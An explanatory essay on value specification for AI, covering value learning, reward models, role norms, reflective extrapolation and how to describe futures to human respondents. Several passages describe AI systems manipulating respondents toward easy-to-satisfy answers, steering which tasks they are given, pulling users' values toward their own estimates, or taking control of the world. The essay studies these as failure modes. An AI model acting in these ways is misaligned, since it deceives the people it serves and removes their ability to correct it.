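# Learning what the future should look like from human answers: value specification for AI

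## Why an AI system would ask people what future they want

Value specification is the part of AI research about how to tell a system which outcomes count as good. A system that chooses between courses of action needs a standard for choosing. Researchers call this standard its *specification*, and it may be a formula, a trained scorer, a list of criteria or a written document. For a narrow job it can be short. A chess program needs the rules of chess and a way to tell a win from a loss. A system that plans research or advises a government affects how people will live for decades, so its specification would have to cover which futures people want, and nobody has written that down. One proposal is that the system should ask people, learn from their answers, and help them find out what they value as it asks.

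Suppose machines take over much of the work in a country, so the same output needs far fewer hours of human work. The country could use the gains to shorten the working week at the same income, raise incomes for people who work as long as before, or give everyone an equal share, whether or not they work. An AI system has the job of advising on the choice.

*Elicitation* is getting people to express what they want, through questions or other prompts. The person who answers is the *respondent*. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as a respondent's ranking of a shorter work week above a higher income. A *value* is a lasting reason behind such rankings. For example, she may want time with her children, and would rank many other things for the same reason. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *Aggregation* is combining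 many people's answers into one ranking, text or score.

### Why a capable system needs a criterion

Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, argued that even a very clever system could not work out the right goal from facts alone. He drew on David Hume's observation that no list of facts about how the world is contains a statement of how it ought to be. The advising system might forecast exactly what each use of the gains would bring, and when, but it could not rank the three uses from those forecasts alone. For any mind that prefers one future to another, one can describe a second mind with the same knowledge and the opposite ranking, so the ranking has to come from something other than knowledge. Some philosophers would reply that moral truths bind any rational mind. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, set that dispute aside because nobody can yet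 train a system on such truths, whether or not they exist.

The criterion someone gives a machine may omit something important. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learns to fight from war games may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener worried about speed as much as purpose. People who can watch a machine and stop it can limit the damage from a bad purpose. But when the action is too fast or irreversible for anyone to step in, he wrote, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one we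 really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

An AI system can harm something people care about without aiming to, because its objective leaves that thing out. Stuart Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for a model in which people care about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on one limited resource, but the system's score counts only some of them. Whenever an uncounted attribute is above its lowest possible level, the system can raise its score by moving some of the resource from that attribute to a counted one. It therefore keeps doing so until every uncounted attribute is at its lowest level.

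Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four attribute levels at 100, and no level can fall below zero. Utility is highest when each attribute is set at 5, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement sets those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. In the automation case, a system that counts only income likewise has a reason to convert every hour of rest it can into income.

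This depends on the set-up. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that Russell's claim is not immediately obvious, since it might not hold for a system that only has to bring its variables to ordinary, plausible values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system maximises a score that nobody revises. When they let the human change the score at regular intervals, the system did produce value.

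### Why nobody can write it out, or read it off behaviour

A longer list of requirements can still omit something people value. *Value is Complex and Fragile* illustrates this with a story about a device that makes any requested outcome more probable. A man in a wheelchair asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He rewinds time and rules out explosions, but she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After many more attempts, he has carefully defined his mother, her comfort and her health. She arrives safely, but twelve of the thirteen firemen die or suffer crippling injuries.

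People can judge many cases that they could not have listed. Someone who never thought to say "do not maim the firemen" can still see that outcome and know that he does not want it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes this to the implicit nature of most human values, which people rely on without being aware of it. A list of what people want is therefore likely to leave out many of their values. Questions can help because they present people with cases to judge.

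The same essay on complexity illustrates how much a gap in the list could matter by describing a mind that has nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition, and so replays one excellent experience forever. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, objected in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that illustrations like this rely on a quite specific kind of error, deleting one value entirely. A criterion learned from data might instead be slightly wrong everywhere, and it is far from clear that this would ruin the future.

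Two formal papers from 2026 bear on her objection. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, asked how close a system's values have to be to human ones before disaster becomes impossible. In their simplest model, which has a finite number of possible states and none that people rate as perfect, one wrong score is enough to cause disaster. Their example is a railway junction with four settings, the last of which makes two trains collide. People score the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. A system that agrees on the first three but scores the collision at 1 is right about three of the four settings and will crash the trains. They also find conditions under which some criteria take every human value into account and are still disastrous, so leaving out a value is not the only way to fail. But these proofs show only that a bad criterion *could* pass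 the test. They don't estimate how often training would produce one, and Grace's doubt was about likelihood.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measured the length of the list in bits. Their system receives a fixed criterion for outcomes, then learns about its environment and pursues the criterion with great skill. For the result to be safe, the criterion must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

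bits ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

*D* grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The other factor depends on *p*, the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome if it tried. Because any one outcome may be unattainable, the designer has to specify alternatives. If *p* is one in a million, the designer needs about a million of them. For a system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues guess that each outcome would take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of outcomes.

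The theorem assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is false of human values. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the system generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the burden stays large. They also grant that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed score are benign, and prove that a system of limited capability can do useful work with a crude score. The most important condition for asking is that the score is fixed. It has to cover a million alternatives because the designer writes it before anyone knows which outcomes are within reach. A system that asks as it goes can ask about the options it actually faces. Marklund and colleagues list such querying as a possible remedy, but leave open when it would avert catastrophe.

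An AI system could learn a good deal about what people want by watching them instead of asking, but the same behaviour can fit different preferences. A man who works fifty hours a week may want the money, may want more free time but be bad at acting on that wish, or may have no employer nearby who offers shorter hours. As Cross and colleagues recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that the preferences of an agent who is not fully rational cannot be inferred from its behaviour without an assumption about how the agent turns preferences into actions. Behaviour also records only choices between options that people have had, so it cannot show whether they would accept an equal share of an automated economy, which nobody has yet been offered.

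An answer is also behaviour, so this proof applies to answers too. But asking lets the questioner choose the options, including the shorter working week that no employer offers, and ask people for their reasons.

### Learning the criterion from evidence

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Daniel Dewey formalized the idea in 2011 in "Learning What to Value". His system starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. Everything it observes can shift those probabilities. To choose an action, it considers the futures that might follow and scores each one by every utility function in the pool. It weights each score by the probability that the function would have given the evidence available in that future. "Value learners & wireheading" illustrates the rule with a drone that has to deliver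 a sandwich and can fly either to its owner's home or to the workplace.

The automation case shows what the rule does. The scores below, from 0 to 10, and the probabilities are invented.

| What the respondent may value most | Shorter week | Higher incomes | Equal sharing | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Income | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
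| Equality | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **Expected score before the answer** | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | | |
| **Expected score after the answer** | 7.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 | | |

Before asking anything, the system recommends equal sharing, which no possible respondent would find disastrous. It then asks whether the respondent would rather have a shorter week or a higher income. She picks the shorter week. To learn from her answer, the system needs an *answer model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is given what the respondent values. Suppose someone who cares most about free time would give this answer nine times in ten, someone who cares most about income two times in ten, and someone who cares most about equality three times in ten. The system multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding figure, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the last column. It now recommends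 the shorter week.

The system can run this calculation for both possible answers before it says anything. Advising at once has an expected score of 6.0, while asking first and then advising has one of about 7.6. That difference is Dewey's reason for asking. This reason depends only on the system being uncertain about what the respondent values and believing that her answer is evidence, so the system doesn't have to be courteous or deferential.

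If an AI system's updating rule treats whatever the respondent ends up saying as the truth about her values, the system can gain by steering her towards an answer that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied systems that manipulate their own learning in this way. He found that the problem can be fully solved for systems that assign probabilities to utility functions, but added that nobody yet knew how to build general systems of that kind.

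### From one respondent to everyone

Dewey defines a pool of utility functions mathematically but leaves open where the evidence about them comes from. Irving and Askell propose asking people a very large number of questions about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, training a model on the answers, and optimising the AI system to score well according to that model. A model that predicts how highly people would rate an output or outcome is now usually called a *reward model*. The hope is that it learns the rules behind people's judgements in the way people know them, approximately and without being able to state them.

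Irving and Askell divide the work into three subproblems: defining human values satisfactorily, gathering data that fit the definition, and finding learning methods that generalise reliably from the data. The definition comes first because it determines which data are needed. If "what the respondent values" means her first reaction, a quick survey on the working week is enough. But Irving and Askell roughly define values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", and a quick survey does not measure that. The respondent may be biased, may know nothing about how a shorter week would affect hospitals, or may face a question too large for anyone to think through in an afternoon. Irving and Askell are therefore interested in what people would answer without those limits, and in debate between AI systems as a way to help a human judge get closer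 to that answer.

In 2019 they were unsure about all three subproblems. The third has since become everyday engineering, at least in its basic form. Marklund and colleagues describe fitting a neural network to people's choices between two alternatives as common practice. But the theorem in the same paper is a reason for caution, because it covers criteria learned from answers as well as those typed in by hand. A reward model that developers train once and then optimise without limit is again a fixed criterion. Dewey's learner is protected because it stays unsure and can keep asking.

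A more basic objection is that a system that has read most of what people have written might predict their answers well enough that it would not need to ask. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers this objection for the choice of research questions. It grants the premise but argues that such choices get their authority from deliberation among the people they affect, so even a correct choice by the AI would bypass the process through which a community decides what it cares about. The paper admits that human judgement can be slow, biased or open to capture. Still, if its argument is right, asking people gives a choice authority as well as making it more accurate, so better prediction would not remove every reason to ask.

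Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, brought the two reasons together in a 2017 talk at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded to work on risks from powerful technology. He called for designs for explicit mechanisms to collect global opinion on what a good future should look like, but did not propose one himself. He wanted the mechanisms to be open to inspection and hard to game, and nobody to be able to gain from them except as a random member of humanity. AI builders could then show that they were working towards a future that others had chosen too, and the mechanisms might eventually guide a superhuman system.

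Tallinn also explained why simply asking people would not be enough. Much of what they value is too obvious to mention (his favourite example was a planet at roughly room temperature). Values keep changing, and combining those of many people leads to paradoxes. People also say they value one thing when they actually value another. This last problem is more a reason not to take answers at face value than a reason not to ask, since behaviour can mislead too, as the man with the fifty-hour week shows. But if a respondent says she wants the higher income, and would want the free time after a month of thinking about it, whoever builds the mechanism has to decide which of the two the system should learn.

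## Deciding what the answers should specify

If a respondent wants a higher income now but would want free time after a month of thinking, an AI designer could try to learn either preference. Researchers often don't say which one they mean. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers from up to November 2023. They found that some papers didn't define "value alignment", and that the definitions in the others were diverse and often shallow.

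*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose a minister tells the advising system to raise incomes as far as possible. If the system follows her *instructions* literally, it might recommend a seventy-hour week. If it follows her *intentions*, it will know that she did not mean that, but her intention may rest on bad information or serve a bad purpose.

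*Revealed preferences* are the ones people show through behaviour such as how much they work and spend. Gabriel objects that people adapt to what they have, so those who have had few chances may want little because they believe they can't hope for more. *Informed preferences* are what people would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. Using these corrects for ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. *Interests* are whatever is objectively good for people, such as health, security and friendship. Researchers can partly measure these without asking people what they prefer. But a person isn't entitled to steal just because it is in her interest. *Values*, in Gabriel's list, are beliefs about what the system morally ought to do, and they can cover justice, animals and people not yet born.

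Gabriel prefers values, stated as principles, partly because a set of principles can accommodate the other options. For instance, a rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others lets the minister give instructions but limits what she can order. Gabriel also rejects behaviour as a sufficient guide, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

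Whoever writes the questions must also consider what a respondent can judge. She might judge a whole future, a piece of work, an adviser's conduct, her own second thoughts, or what should remain possible.

### A score for every future

*Ambitious value learning* is the attempt to learn a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a system more capable than people can maximise it and improve the world more than they could. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defines it this way in *What is ambitious value learning?* and contrasts it with learning to imitate people, which at best matches what they can already do. He asks only whether such a function could *define* good behaviour, so he ignores practical limits. He assumes that the learner has unlimited computing power and can see what a person would do if placed in any simulated world with false memories of the life that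 led there.

Real respondents would have to compare complete futures and show how strongly they prefer one to another. The textbook way to measure the strength of a preference is to offer a gamble. Suppose a respondent's best future is a century of short working weeks, which scores 1, and her worst is a century in which a few owners keep all the gains, which scores 0. The system offers her a choice between a century of higher incomes for certain and a gamble between the best future and the worst. If she finds the two equally good when the gamble gives a 70% chance of the best future, higher incomes score 0.7. Each option has to describe what happens to families, politics and other countries over decades, as well as the working week, because the function has to score all of it.

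In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to avoid such enormous questions. People constantly compare situations in their heads that differ in only one or two respects, and he called these comparisons partial preferences. A respondent may prefer a free Friday to a working one at the same pay, and higher pay to lower pay for the same hours. Armstrong's plan is to collect many of these preferences, weight them, and combine them into one utility function. Where they conflict, the system uses the person's views about her own preferences, for example that money matters to her more than it should. Armstrong wanted a function good enough to avoid disaster and did not claim it would be the person's one true utility function.

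The hard part is weighting the preferences. The two comparisons above don't determine how many free Fridays a pay rise is worth, so the method of synthesis has to set the weights, and two reasonable methods may set them differently. To do better than people do themselves, a system also has to identify which of their choices were mistakes. If it treats the fifty-hour week as what the man wants, it will give him more weeks like it. Shah thought that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong aim.

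Some critics go further and deny that there is any function to find, since people contradict themselves. Shah replied, in the discussion under his post, that one could in principle rank every possible course of action and use any utility function that scores the best one highest. A commenter answered that he did not know what "best" meant apart from somebody's judgement. Shah also pointed out that a slightly wrong function might lead to a future only slightly worse than the best. That holds if the errors are small in the places where the system will act, but in the railway example of Cross and colleagues, one wrong score was enough to crash the trains.

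### Preferences about one task

*Narrow value learning* requires much less. The system learns what people want from one kind of task and applies what it learned only to that kind of task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) credits the contrast between narrow and ambitious value learning to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In the automation case, the ministry could keep the choice among the three policies for itself and have the system write the briefing paper. The respondent would then say which of two drafts explains more clearly what each policy would cost a family like hers, which she can do without any view about the next century.

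Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise preferences as a target, but accept them for systems of limited scope. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single score represents their ranking well enough. If such a system learns the score badly, it does its task poorly, but the damage is limited to that task. Much existing training is similarly narrow. People who rate a language model's answers typically judge how well each answer follows the instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a model trained on those ratings is unlikely to generalise to other contexts.

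This becomes a problem once a company wants one assistant for everything. The obvious fix is to learn a separate score for each task and add them up over time:

total score = R(*s*₁, *c*₁) + R(*s*₂, *c*₂) + … + R(*s*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

Here *s* is the state of the world at each step and *c* is the task the user has set. A system that maximises this total has a reason to influence which tasks it gets. Suppose it can expect 9 points for a tidy summary and 5 for a forecast, which is hard to get right. It gains 4 points whenever it persuades the ministry to ask for a summary instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that compares outcomes only within the same sequence of tasks and has no preference between sequences. It would gain nothing by steering the ministry. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

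Even if someone solves that, a good briefing paper leaves the ministry to choose a future. People may want exactly that from the paper. Gabriel cautions that a system built to such modest aims can be safe and reliable and still be far from producing what people would most like to have.

### How a good adviser behaves

An assistant that serves a ministry for years will get requests nobody foresaw, so it needs a guide to conduct that applies across tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the norms of its role as that guide. The people the system affects would agree on what a good adviser or tutor does, and the system would learn to meet that standard. It would still learn each user's preferences, but as information it needs to do the job well.

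Their first objection to making preferences themselves the target, which *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) shares, is that a record of preferences captures what someone chose but not why. Two respondents may both pick the shorter week, one to be with her children and the other because he distrusts any promise of higher pay. If the government makes the promise legally binding, he may switch but she won't. A system that stored only their choices could not have predicted this. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that such a system struggles to tell moral progress from arbitrary change, because it treats any new preference as no better or worse than the old one.

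A respondent may also be unable to say whether a shorter week is better or worse than equal sharing. If she valued the two exactly equally, adding £50 a year to the shorter week would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, the two were never equal to her, and no pair of numbers describes her view. A utility function must still rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant would recognise the choice as hard, help her understand it, and remain agnostic about which option is best. It would also avoid assuming that it knows what she values, let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people on her behalf.

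In the automation case, the question is now about the adviser's conduct. *Most voters want higher incomes, but the adviser expects them to regret it. Should it recommend higher incomes, warn them, or set out all three policies and recommend none?* Respondents have some practice at judging conduct, since they have judged doctors, teachers and officials all their lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already partly ask about conduct when they have people rate answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, because those ratings are evidence about a standard, whatever the developers call them.

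*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects a single target learned from people's ratings, and Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) applies the argument to hospitals. Nurses may learn to put holistic care and speaking up for the patient first, while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. A target learned from both groups' pooled preferences may fit neither job.

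But the norms for human advisers work partly because the advisers are human. A lobbyist can meet only a few politicians a day, while an AI adviser could hold a private, well-prepared conversation with every voter in the country without breaking any rule written for lobbyists. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) treats it as an open question how far people will apply the norms of human relationships to AI systems in the same roles. Defenders of role norms can reply that people will write new ones, and that a system unsure what a norm requires can ask before it acts. The system could also point out where the rules conflict and propose changes, which people could then adopt or reject. This reply is strongest if AI takes over work gradually, so that people have time to notice which old norms no longer work.

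Someone also has to decide whose norms count. Gabriel argues for fair principles, which free and equal people could accept for their own different reasons while continuing to disagree about religion and ethics. He prefers this to finding the true morality and building it into AI, because he thinks it very unlikely that any moral theory we can now point to is the whole truth. Even if one were, its believers could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, so putting it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who disagree.

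Human rights are a natural candidate because many traditions support them, but Gabriel finds a trade-off. Prohibitions on harming people are widely accepted but leave most choices open. Rights to goods such as health care would give the advising system much more guidance on how to divide the gains, but fewer people accept them. Gabriel also considers John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. A respondent would choose a rule for sharing the gains without knowing whether she would own the machines or lose her job to them. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people in this position might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose.

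A fair procedure can still produce a bad principle, and someone who believes in moral truth will say that this matters more than fairness. Gabriel partly agrees. He thinks designers may have to build in limits against oppressive practices, even ones that a society widely supports. Setting those limits brings back some judgement about what is right, though much less than a complete moral theory would require.

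### What people would want after more thought

Principles and reactions to particular cases often clash. A respondent may believe that people should keep what they earn, and also feel that a nurse replaced by a machine deserves part of what the machine produces. She can change the principle, perhaps by deciding that nobody earns the gains from automation in the ordinary sense, or she can decide that her sympathy for the nurse misled her. If she keeps revising her principles and reactions in light of each other until they agree, she reaches what Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. If this is the target, the system should learn the views she would end up with and treat her current answers as evidence about them.

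Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to all of humanity and has the machine work out the result. The system would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. *New year, new research agenda post* quotes this definition with approval, arguing that nobody really wants an AI that conforms to the average judgement of the present day. It gives the example of a smoker. An observer can predict his behaviour well by assuming that he wants cigarettes, but he would like anyone who models him to treat his smoking as an addiction. The essay sketches a learner that infers such higher-order preferences, uses them to adjust its rules for interpreting him, then runs again with the new rules.

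Respondents would therefore have to say which of their reactions they trust and what kind of thinking they would accept as an improvement. In the automation case, one question might be: *Suppose that after a year of four-day weeks you missed your job and wanted the fifth day back. Would you have learned something about yourself, or just failed to adjust?* Specifying the target requires only the respondent's view of what would count as thinking well. Helping people think such questions through is a separate problem.

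The values a person reaches through reflection may depend on the route the reflection takes. In the discussion of Shah's post, one commenter argued that different life experiences make someone a different person with different values. Shah thought the worry applied even to the considered goals someone forms from now on. Someone who hears a convincing moral argument A and never hears B may end up with different goals than if she had heard only B. Another participant broadly agreed, but hoped that the order of the arguments alone would rarely overturn something he now considers very important, as long as nobody was trying to push him. He expected most routes to end near his present deepest commitments, which is an empirical claim that nobody in the exchange had data on.

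Yudkowsky's definition contains a partial answer, because it includes only wishes that converge. If a system could model a hundred ways a respondent might spend a year thinking about the gains from automation, and 95 of them led her to prefer the shorter week, that would be a good reason to say she would want it. If 50 led her to the shorter week and 50 to higher incomes, extrapolation would not favor either one, though the country would still need a policy.

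Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that reflection is always a good guide. It is when people change their minds because they learned a fact or noticed a bad inference. But values also change through drift, or because someone takes up a new way of life, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. A new parent may want different things without having been wrong before. If a system aims for the views people hold at the end of reflection, its designers need a reason to favour the later self. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves together, but leaves open how much weight each should get.

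### Keeping good futures within reach

If working out what people want takes decades, they may do better not to choose a final future now. The *long reflection* is a proposed period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and thinks carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave a reason for caution in their 2025 essay series "Better Futures", arguing that a near-best future is a narrow target, which even a safe and rich civilisation could miss through a single moral mistake that it never corrects. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a society well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be.

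A respondent can help with this without knowing which future is best, but she has to recognise what would make it hard to change course. In the automation case, the question becomes *Whichever policy the country adopts, what should people still be able to change in twenty years?* A parliament can lengthen the working week again by passing a law, but an equal share of the gains may be harder to recover if a later government cancels it, because people whose work nobody needs can no longer strike to get it back. So she might accept any of the three policies on the condition that the public keeps some control over the machines.

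A system that learns people's values faithfully could itself make change harder. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values move towards whatever suits current circumstances, at a rate *w*. The assistant keeps an estimate of the person's values and updates it at a rate *λ*. Because she relies on the assistant, it also pulls her values back towards that estimate, with a strength *α*. If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, and one leaves out random changes and the influence of other people, the update rules imply that her values settle at a fixed distance behind:

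distance behind = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

With no pull from the assistant, the distance is *v* / *w*. If the pull is four times the assistant's update rate, the distance is five times as large. She may not notice, because in the model she trusts the assistant as long as it agrees with her, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment should adapt over time. Their result comes from equations and simulations, not data from real users, and the model assumes that each set of circumstances has values that suit it best. Someone who thinks certain values, such as opposition to slavery, should hold in all circumstances would not regard every such delay as a loss.

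*New year, new research agenda post* objects to the long reflection because somebody has to keep the world safe while everyone thinks. If an AI system does this by taking control and preventing anyone from taking it back, the AI must already have acceptable values, and giving it those values is the problem the reflection was supposed to solve. If people use the AI to keep the world safe, they hold enormous power and everyone else has to hope they use it well.

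Defenders can answer that good conditions for thinking are easier to specify than a good final future. The commenter who worried about life experiences proposed something similar under Shah's post. The system would first learn only how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with help and no pressure. Later, it would learn the full utility function from the lives people lead under those conditions. Shah replied that this assumes people are right about the conditions they want. For example, they may ask for freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about some of this, but Shah still thought the result might be close enough for a great future. The case for this target depends on people being more reliable about the conditions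 for good thinking than about its conclusions. That is plausible, but questions about those conditions need as much care as any others.

### Matching the target to the decision

A system can use several of these targets at once. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends layering them, with a universal minimum that no system may violate, local norms above it, and each user's preferences within those limits. It also advises researchers who have measured only general preferences not to call them "human values" unless they can justify doing so. Which target should matter most depends on how far a decision's effects reach and whether anyone can undo it.

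| Decision | Target that suits it | Question in the automation case |
|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a limited task that people can check | Narrow preferences about the task | Which of these two briefing papers is clearer about the costs? |
| How a general adviser should behave over years of varied requests | Norms of its role, which the people affected have agreed on | Should it recommend a policy that it expects voters to regret? |
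| Which policy to adopt, when people have time to learn and can revise it later | What people would want after more thought | Which of your reasons would you still accept after a year of shorter weeks? |
| Whether to do something hard to undo while people are divided or poorly informed | Conditions that keep good futures reachable | What should people still be able to change in twenty years? |
| Whether to give a system lasting control that nobody can correct | A utility function over whole futures, which nobody yet knows how to learn reliably: a reason to refuse | Which of these two centuries is better, and by how much? |

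## Describing possible futures so that people can judge them

Before a respondent can compare two futures, somebody has to describe them to her. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines a perfect description, in which a person watches two films, each showing a life she might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. She then says which life she prefers, or that she is indifferent. Russell uses the films to explain what he means by a preference, and does not propose to make them. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he suggests that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and treat the predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete.

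The thought experiment assumes that the films show everything the person cares about, that she can take them in, and that she would make the same choice after living the life she picked. Real descriptions fall short of all three assumptions.

### What a description leaves out

Suppose the advising system tells a respondent that people will work four days a week for the same income, but not who will staff the hospital on Fridays or whether schools will close. To picture a Friday, she has to fill in some of this herself. If she imagines a day with her children and her neighbour imagines an empty town with nothing open, they are judging different futures. A questioner who sees only their answers will think they have different values.

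In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes his reaction to a summary of the novel *Walden Two*. In the summary, members of a community work four hours a day, eat well and spend the rest of their time on things like music and chess. Karnofsky thought each sentence sounded like an improvement on life today, at least for most people. Yet he pictured fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain, none of which the summary mentions.

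He thinks specific descriptions of good futures repel readers because they tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. A utopia has little conflict, but people get much of their humour, friendship and sense of achievement from conflict and difficulty. A writer can describe only a few ways of life, and each appeals to a small part of the population, so applying it to everyone sounds totalitarian. People also value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so any invented world seems to be missing something. A more abstract description, which promises only that people can live as they choose, avoids these problems but is hard to picture.

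Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports a survey of several hundred people in which no utopia averaged as much as 4 on a 5-point scale, but single properties, such as "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict", all scored 4.5 or higher. People may have disliked how the good properties fitted together, or what they imagined in the gaps. The averages don't show which, and this is a problem for any method that learns about features one at a time and adds them up.

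In the most popular utopia, people could do whatever they wanted unless they interfered with someone else's life. The description also stated that everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled, so respondents who gave it a high score may have been approving of the happiness rather than the freedom. A version without that sentence still came third, so the freedom probably had some appeal of its own. But when respondents are told how well everything turns out, they no longer have to judge that part themselves.

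Karnofsky's most cautious format describes the present world with a few changes, such as today's world without cancer. Respondents can fill the gaps from their own lives. This suits a question about the working week five years from now, but it is misleading for a distant future in which machines do most of the work, because that shift would also change who has bargaining power and what children study for.

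People's reactions to distant futures may also mislead. Karnofsky suggests that many things about the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, although a person who lived through the changes one at a time might feel fine about them. If he is right, a respondent's disgust at a strange future is only weak evidence that it would be bad. Nor would her getting used to it be strong evidence that it was good, since people get used to bad conditions too. Asking her an open question about what she hopes for would avoid influencing her with someone else's description, but she would then have to invent the future herself.

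A longer film would leave out less, but Stuart Armstrong argued in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019) that people can absorb only a limited amount of description, and much less if it must not fundamentally change their values. One commenter on the essay asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. By the end of a film as long as a life, the viewer might no longer have the preferences the questioner wanted to measure. So a description should aim to include whatever could change the viewer's choice, rather than everything that would happen.

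### Whether the choice would last

Even with a good description, the respondent has to predict how she would feel about living in that future. Psychologists call this *affective forecasting*. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after learning whether they had got tenure, a permanent post. On a 7-point scale, they predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they did not. Professors who had been through the decision within the previous five years reported about 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they had not. The forecasters expected a gap of 2.5 points, but the actual gap was about half a point. Gilbert and colleagues argued that people overlook how well they will later cope with bad news and explain it away. The forecasts and the reports came from different people, though.

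In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Linda Levine and colleagues challenged the usual interpretation of such results. They argued that people who forecast their happiness after an event tend to think the question is about how they will feel when they focus on the event. Researchers later ask them how they feel in general, when they may be thinking about something else. In studies of an election and an exam, participants predicted their feelings about the event itself quite accurately. They overestimated their feelings when researchers asked how they felt in general without mentioning the event again. Gilbert and his colleague Timothy Wilson disputed this in 2013 and maintained that the bias is real.

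In the automation case, *How would you feel about the shorter week?* and *How would a normal week feel?* are different questions. A respondent might correctly predict that she would be delighted whenever she thought about her free Fridays, but be wrong about how much happier she would be on an ordinary Tuesday. She may also want the shorter week for reasons other than how it feels, such as fairness to people with small children, and a bad forecast of her happiness would not affect those reasons.

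Another approach is to show people what might happen before they judge. *RLHS* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method that shows evaluators simulated later outcomes of an AI consultant's advice. A person may rate confident advice highly at first, then change her mind after seeing what it would have led her to buy. Across three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, the method gave users better results than training on immediate ratings, and their satisfaction stayed high. The consequences of a purchase are fairly easy to simulate, but *RLHS* acknowledges that one simple query may miss causes that unfold over many stages, as they would in a national change in working hours.

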